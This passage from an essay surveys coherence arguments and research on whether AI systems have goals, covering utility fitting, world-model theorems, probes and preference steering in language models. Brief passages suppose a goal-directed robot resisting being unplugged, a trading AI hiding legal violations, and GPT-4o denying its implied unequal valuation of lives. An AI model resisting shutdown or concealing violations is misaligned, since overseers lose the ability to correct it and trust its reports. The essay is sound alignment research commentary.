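One respondent split the argument into two claims. The first is that outcomes are what matter to the agent, for some reason still to be given. The second is that, if so, a very capable agent will act like a utility maximizer, with the dangers people worry about. Reinforcement learning is a good reason to believe the first claim, and the respondent expected future powerful AIs to care almost entirely about outcomes. But this expectation comes from a prediction about how companies will train AI, not from a coherence theorem. One can define coherence as being effective at bringing about future outcomes,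 but then goals follow more or less by definition.

Another commenter objected that "coherence arguments" had always been a loose name for a family of arguments, including ones about training. This objection is mostly about terminology. Whatever the name covers, the prediction about training needs its own evidence, and it could become false if companies changed how they train AI.

Another good test case from the thread is a class of teenagers running a pretend stock market. They all want the prices to show numbers they find funny, and none of them cares about finishing with the most play money. This would create many easy profits. Someone answered that these students would soon run out of money, leaving more careful traders to set the prices. This is probably true if at least a few people in the room want to get rich. The market then rewards coherence about money, because traders need money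 to keep trading.

### Preferences about actions

A LessWrong post from May 2026 argues that developers could train useful agents whose goals concern something besides outcomes. For example, suppose one trading program maximizes only profit. A second program gets 1 point for copying the first whenever the first would make a legal trade. When the first would break the law, the second gets 1 point for making no trade. It gets 0 for anything else. The second program maximizes a utility function, so its preferences are as coherent as the first program's. It also earns about the same profits when the best trade is legal, and it has no incentive to break the law when the best trade is illegal.

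Shah had already shown that such utility functions exist, but his example was a robot that only twitched, whereas the trading program does useful work. By the post's very rough estimate, building it this way would double the cost of training, because developers would first train the profit seeker and then train an imitator with the restriction added. Companies might pay that much for an agent they could trust with their accounts.

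The post concedes several difficulties. A developer can measure profit every day, while courts may take years to decide whether a trade was legal. A very capable AI might hide its violations, and the original profit seeker could do harm before anyone had trained its safer imitator. The author also doesn't know how to tell whether an AI's respect for the rules would survive as it became more capable. These are serious problems, and a company in a race might well choose the simpler program. But they concern cost and competition, which the money pump argument doesn't address, and both programs could be equally hard to exploit.

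### Firms and training runs

The argument from training resembles Friedman's argument about firms. In both cases something outside the agent, either profit or the training score, determines what survives, and a prediction has to specify what that is. Nobody could have predicted cigarette prices just by assuming that tobacco companies are coherent about *something*. Friedman's economists assumed that the companies wanted profit, and anyone making the argument about AI has to specify what its training rewards.

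Developers have more control over this than anyone has over a market. They can reward an AI for the state it leaves the world in or for how it acts along the way, and these choices may produce agents with very different preferences. A score also covers only the training tasks. If no task includes the circle of trades, a circular preference among fruits does not lower the score and may survive.

The comparison with firms is weakest once training is over. A firm still in the market loses money if it starts to price badly, however good its record. An AI in use may lose its owner's money through a mistake without changing, unless somebody retrains it or it can correct itself. It may also have avoided waste in training either because it was pursuing an outcome or because it had learned a suitable habit for each kind of task. Both would have earned the same score, but they could lead to very different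 behavior in a situation that the training never included.

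## How to tell whether an AI has goals or only acts as if it did

To tell whether an AI is pursuing an outcome or has only learned good habits, we need to know what pursuing an outcome consists of. Richard Ngo thought nobody had explained this. In a 2021 reply to Grace, he distinguished two senses of expected utility maximization. In the behavioral sense, an agent maximizes a utility function if its behavior fits one, which Shah had shown to be true of every agent. In the internal sense, an agent does so only if something inside it serves as the utility function.

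Grace needed the internal sense, because she was writing about agents whose preferences really do conflict, however an observer might explain their behavior. But when she tried to define a preference, she suggested something like a tendency to act in favor of certain outcomes across a range of circumstances, which is another description of behavior. Ngo sympathized, since he thought cognitive science was not yet advanced enough to offer anything better. He said he didn't know what Grace's claim meant and doubted that anyone else did, but he didn't call it false.

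### Health points

Ngo compared utility to health points in games. A character loses points when injured and dies at zero. Someone could prove theorems about health points, such as that having more is always good. Real people also die if they take too much damage, so in a loose sense they must have something like health points, but a doctor won't find that number anywhere in a patient's body.

Daniel Kokotajlo, another AI researcher, answered that health points could still be a large advance. He imagined a proof that the best way to decide which patients to treat first is to give each of them a number, with similar injuries lowering it by similar amounts and death likely at zero. A bullet in the thigh, for example, might take five points from anyone. Doctors would learn a great deal from such a proof, even if it took the idea of damage for granted. Ngo agreed that it would help with triage,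 much as utilities help in economics. But he expected trouble if engineers tried to design an artificial liver with as many health points as possible, because the concept has no clear meaning for cells or metabolic pathways.

Both points seem right, because they apply to different tasks. Someone predicting an AI's choices in familiar conditions can use utilities the way the doctors would use health points. Someone who wants to change an AI's goals, or to know what it will do in conditions nobody has observed, is in a position more like the liver designer's.

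The internal sense of having goals would be clear enough if a system stored a utility function and chose its actions by maximizing it. In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, Shah expected such a system to be goal-directed most of the time, because a function has to be fairly simple to be stored explicitly, and he thought simple functions were especially likely to produce goals. Even twitching could become a goal this way. A robot that just twitches won't resist being unplugged, but one that stores the rule "one point per twitch" and plans ahead to collect points has a reason to stop anyone from unplugging it.

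### The shorter description

Researchers can help tell whether a system has goals, without looking inside it, by asking which description predicts it best. Ronny Fernandez (2019), in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, accepted that a utility function can fit any behavior and asked when it is a good idea to use one. In principle, a person could predict a chess program's next move by working through its source code on paper, but it is much quicker to ask what move would help it win. A program that prints "twitch" over and over is far shorter than one that models the whole world and looks for the action with the highest utility, and it predicts the twitching robot just as well. By this test, the chess program is goal-directed and the robot isn't.

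Fernandez offered two versions of the test. In one, the best description is the one that takes the observer the least time and effort. Shah replied that many people have no better model of a laptop than one in which it pursues a goal, yet they needn't worry that it will take over the world. In the other version, the best description is the shortest computer program that predicts the system's behavior. This version doesn't depend on what the observer knows, and changing the programming language changes the length of the shortest program by at most a fixed amount. But that amount could decide the result for a simple system, and no general method exists for finding the shortest program.

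The test fixes the main fault of a utility function invented after the behavior is observed, which is that it predicts nothing. But it doesn't show how the system works, any more than predicting a billiard player's shots shows how the player chooses them. Another commenter pointed out that to learn whether a planned AI would deceive its makers, someone would have to work out its behavior and compare it with that of various maximizers. By then, they could probably answer the question about deception directly.

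### What success requires

Richens, Abel and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved in *General agents contain world models* (2025) that some kinds of success require an agent to have a world model. They studied agents that receive a goal and act on it. The environment has finitely many states, and some series of actions leads from any state to any other. The agent always sees which state it is in. Each action has a fixed probability *P* of leading from one state to another, and these probabilities together make up the world model.

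A goal can be a sequence of up to *n* subgoals, or a choice between such sequences. The agent's failure rate is at most *δ* if its chance of achieving each goal is at least 1 − *δ* times the best possible chance. The theorem is that an observer can then estimate every *P* from the agent's choices alone, with an error no larger than

√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)) ).

For instance, if an agent handles goals with 101 subgoals at a failure rate of 10%, the observer can estimate a probability of 50% to within about 7.5 percentage points. With 10,001 subgoals, the error is less than one point.

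The method relies on either-or goals. Suppose a robot often has to push a sticky door. An observer tells it either to press a red button and then have the door open at most 60 times in 100 pushes, or to press a blue button and then have it open more than 60 times. A competent robot will press the button that goes with the more likely result. The observer repeats this with other numbers in place of 60, and can estimate how often the door opens from the number at which the robot switches buttons.

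In the concert example, the observer stated the odds and worked out the utilities from the choices, whereas here the observer states the goal and works out the odds. Because the goal is stated at the start, the result can't be used to infer what the agent would pursue if nobody gave it a goal.

The word "contain" in the title could also mislead. Richens and colleagues make clear that they have proved only that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses one to plan. A gigantic lookup table that listed a good action for every goal and history would satisfy the theorem, and an observer could recover the same probabilities from it.

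Even so, the result from Richens and colleagues goes beyond the "as if" theorems. An observer may be able to assign beliefs and utilities to an agent that acts completely at random, but those beliefs are not evidence of what the agent has learned. In the new theorem, the probabilities must approximately match the actual environment. An agent must have them only if it can plan beyond the next step. Richens and colleagues proved that an agent can be perfect at bringing about immediate results while its choices reveal nothing about the probabilities.

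They tested a simplified version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. All their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals. A 2026 paper, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment. So an AI that can carry out long and varied instructions has learned a lot about its world, and that knowledge would help it pursue goals of its own, if it had any.

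### Choices between 500 outcomes

Other researchers have looked for the goals themselves in large language models, the systems behind chatbots. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models to choose between two outcomes at a time from a list of 500, which included receiving a kayak, a cut in global poverty and an asteroid devastating the Earth. The models could answer only "A" or "B". The researchers presented each pair in both orders and usually asked each question ten times.

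Because a model may answer the same question differently on different occasions, they fitted utilities that vary at random. Each outcome *x* has an average utility *μ*(*x*) and a variance *σ*²(*x*), and the probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

Φ( (*μ*(*x*) − *μ*(*y*)) / √(*σ*²(*x*) + *σ*²(*y*)) ),

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. If *x* is better by 1 on average and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 84% of the time. With 500 outcomes there are 124,750 pairs, and this formula describes all of them with 1,000 numbers. That is a large saving, provided that the numbers also predict choices that the researchers left out when fitting them.

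They did, and larger models had better predictions and fewer cycles like the one with the apple, the banana and the cherry. Choosing at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of trios of outcomes, while the largest models produced one in less than 1%. In larger models, the utility of a lottery was also closer to the average utility of its prizes. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

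Some of the utilities were disturbing. The choices of OpenAI's GPT-4o implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, although it might deny this if asked directly.

Mazeika and colleagues used linear probes to look for evidence inside the models. As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a weighted sum of these numbers, with weights chosen here to predict the utility of the outcome described in the text. In larger models, the probes came closer to the accuracy of the directly fitted utilities. The researchers concluded that the models contain representations of utility.

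However, a probe can predict a quantity that the model never uses. The activations for a sentence about an asteroid presumably carry information about death and destruction. A probe could combine this information into a good estimate of the utility even if the model never did.

### Changing the question

The utilities might also depend on how the researchers asked. Mazeika and colleagues repeated the questions for GPT-4o and its smaller version in seven languages, with typing errors, with different phrasing and labels, and in the middle of long software logs. The utilities stayed much the same.

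The order of the options mattered more. In close choices, GPT-4o tended to answer "A" and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B", whichever outcome had that label. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as the models' way of expressing indifference when forced to choose, and averaging over the two orders turns it into a 50% preference. But a model with a preferential gap, like Thornley's agent with the egg and the album, might answer the same way. Thornley's test for distinguishing indifference from a preferential gap was to improve one of the options slightly.

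Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested how models' choices change when an option gets better or worse. They took 100 of Mazeika's outcomes, wrote seven versions of each from worst to best, and had models choose between every version and the same 30 rival outcomes. Improving an outcome should never make a coherent model choose it less often over the same rival. Averaged over 16 model setups, the models met this standard in only 59.5% of cases. They could distinguish better versions from worse ones, because when they compared two versions of the same outcome directly, their choices matched the intended order 97.3% of the time.

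Ajayi and colleagues also challenged the claim that coherence grows with scale. These are the shares of cases in which three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 met the standard:

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Letting the models reason before answering helped at every size, but the largest model did worse than the middle one. This is weak evidence about scale, because developers often train small models to imitate larger ones, as the researchers acknowledge.

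The standard is strict, since one small dip anywhere in the seven versions counts as a failure even if the overall trend is upward, as it usually was. It is also lenient, because a model passes if it picks the rival every time, no matter how good the other outcome becomes. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 80.1%, and its choices changed notably little from one version to the next. I would not rank models by these scores, but they show that a utility function can fit one list of outcomes well and still go wrong after small changes to the list.

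### Working for a preferred outcome

People usually try harder for something they want. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether language models do too. They first repeated Mazeika's forced choices with seven models, using outcomes about religions, animals, countries and government policies. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices held back for testing, so this part of Mazeika's work was replicated.

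The models then wrote essays, grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations for an imaginary competition. In the prompt, a sponsor promised to fund an outcome if the model's entry won. The model had ranked this outcome highly in one version of the prompt and low in the other. Other models judged the entries without knowing which version each came from. The entries written for preferred outcomes won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance, and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement.

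The models had room to improve, since the entries they wrote when the prompt urged them to do well won 76.8% of the time against entries written without the urging. The improvement was reliable in 25 of the 28 combinations. The models also wrote worse entries when the prize would fund something harmful.

Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices are not evidence that the preferred outcomes motivate a model. That warning is right, but their experiment doesn't show that the models have no goals. A conscientious translator may care which charity gets the prize money and still take the same care over every job, and models may behave similarly because AI companies train them to be helpful to everyone. The models may also have given little weight to an obviously invented sponsor. Zhou and Ackerman mention another 2026 study, by Katarina Slama and colleagues, in which models' preferences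 matched their donation advice and refusals but had mixed or no effects on task performance. A preference could therefore affect what a model recommends without affecting how hard it works.

### Changing a choice from inside

Researchers can test whether a probed quantity causes choices by changing it and seeing what the model does. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) did this in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* with two models whose internals can be inspected, Google's Gemma-3-27B and Alibaba's Qwen-3.5-122B. They had each model choose which of two tasks to do, fitted utilities to the choices and trained a probe to predict the utilities from activations. On new tasks, the correlation between predicted and fitted utilities was about 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. The probes also beat a comparison probe given only another model's summary of the text, so they were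 probably not just detecting the topic.

The probe's weights define a direction in activation space. While Gemma was reading a pair of tasks, the researchers pushed its activations along this direction for one task and the opposite way for the other. The chance that Gemma chose a given task ranged from about 1% to about 99%, depending on which way they pushed. Pushing equally hard in a random direction had no effect.

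This is the best evidence so far of something inside a language model that both encodes how favorable an option is and helps determine the choice. But it comes from only one model, Gemma. The same methods produced no comparable effect in Qwen, perhaps because its architecture is different. Gilg and colleagues also found several independent directions that track preferences, so they don't claim to have found a single place where Gemma represents its utilities. And choosing between two tasks on a screen is very different from planning for distant outcomes. Gemma could have an internal signal for "more appealing" without multiplying utilities by probabilities or pursuing anything after the task is over.

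The signal also depends on which character the model is playing. When Gemma acted as its usual helpful assistant, the probe gave harmless tasks higher scores than harmful ones. When a prompt told it to play an evil character, the order reversed. Pushing along the direction found in the assistant also controlled the choices of the other characters that Gilg and colleagues tested, and in open-ended conversation it seemed to make the evil character more evil. Some characters may not share this direction, since a probe trained on Qwen's assistant gave essentially no information about a version of Qwen further trained to be a sadist. But in Gemma, at least, the same internal direction can serve opposite preferences, so someone who found it would still need to know which character the model was going to play.
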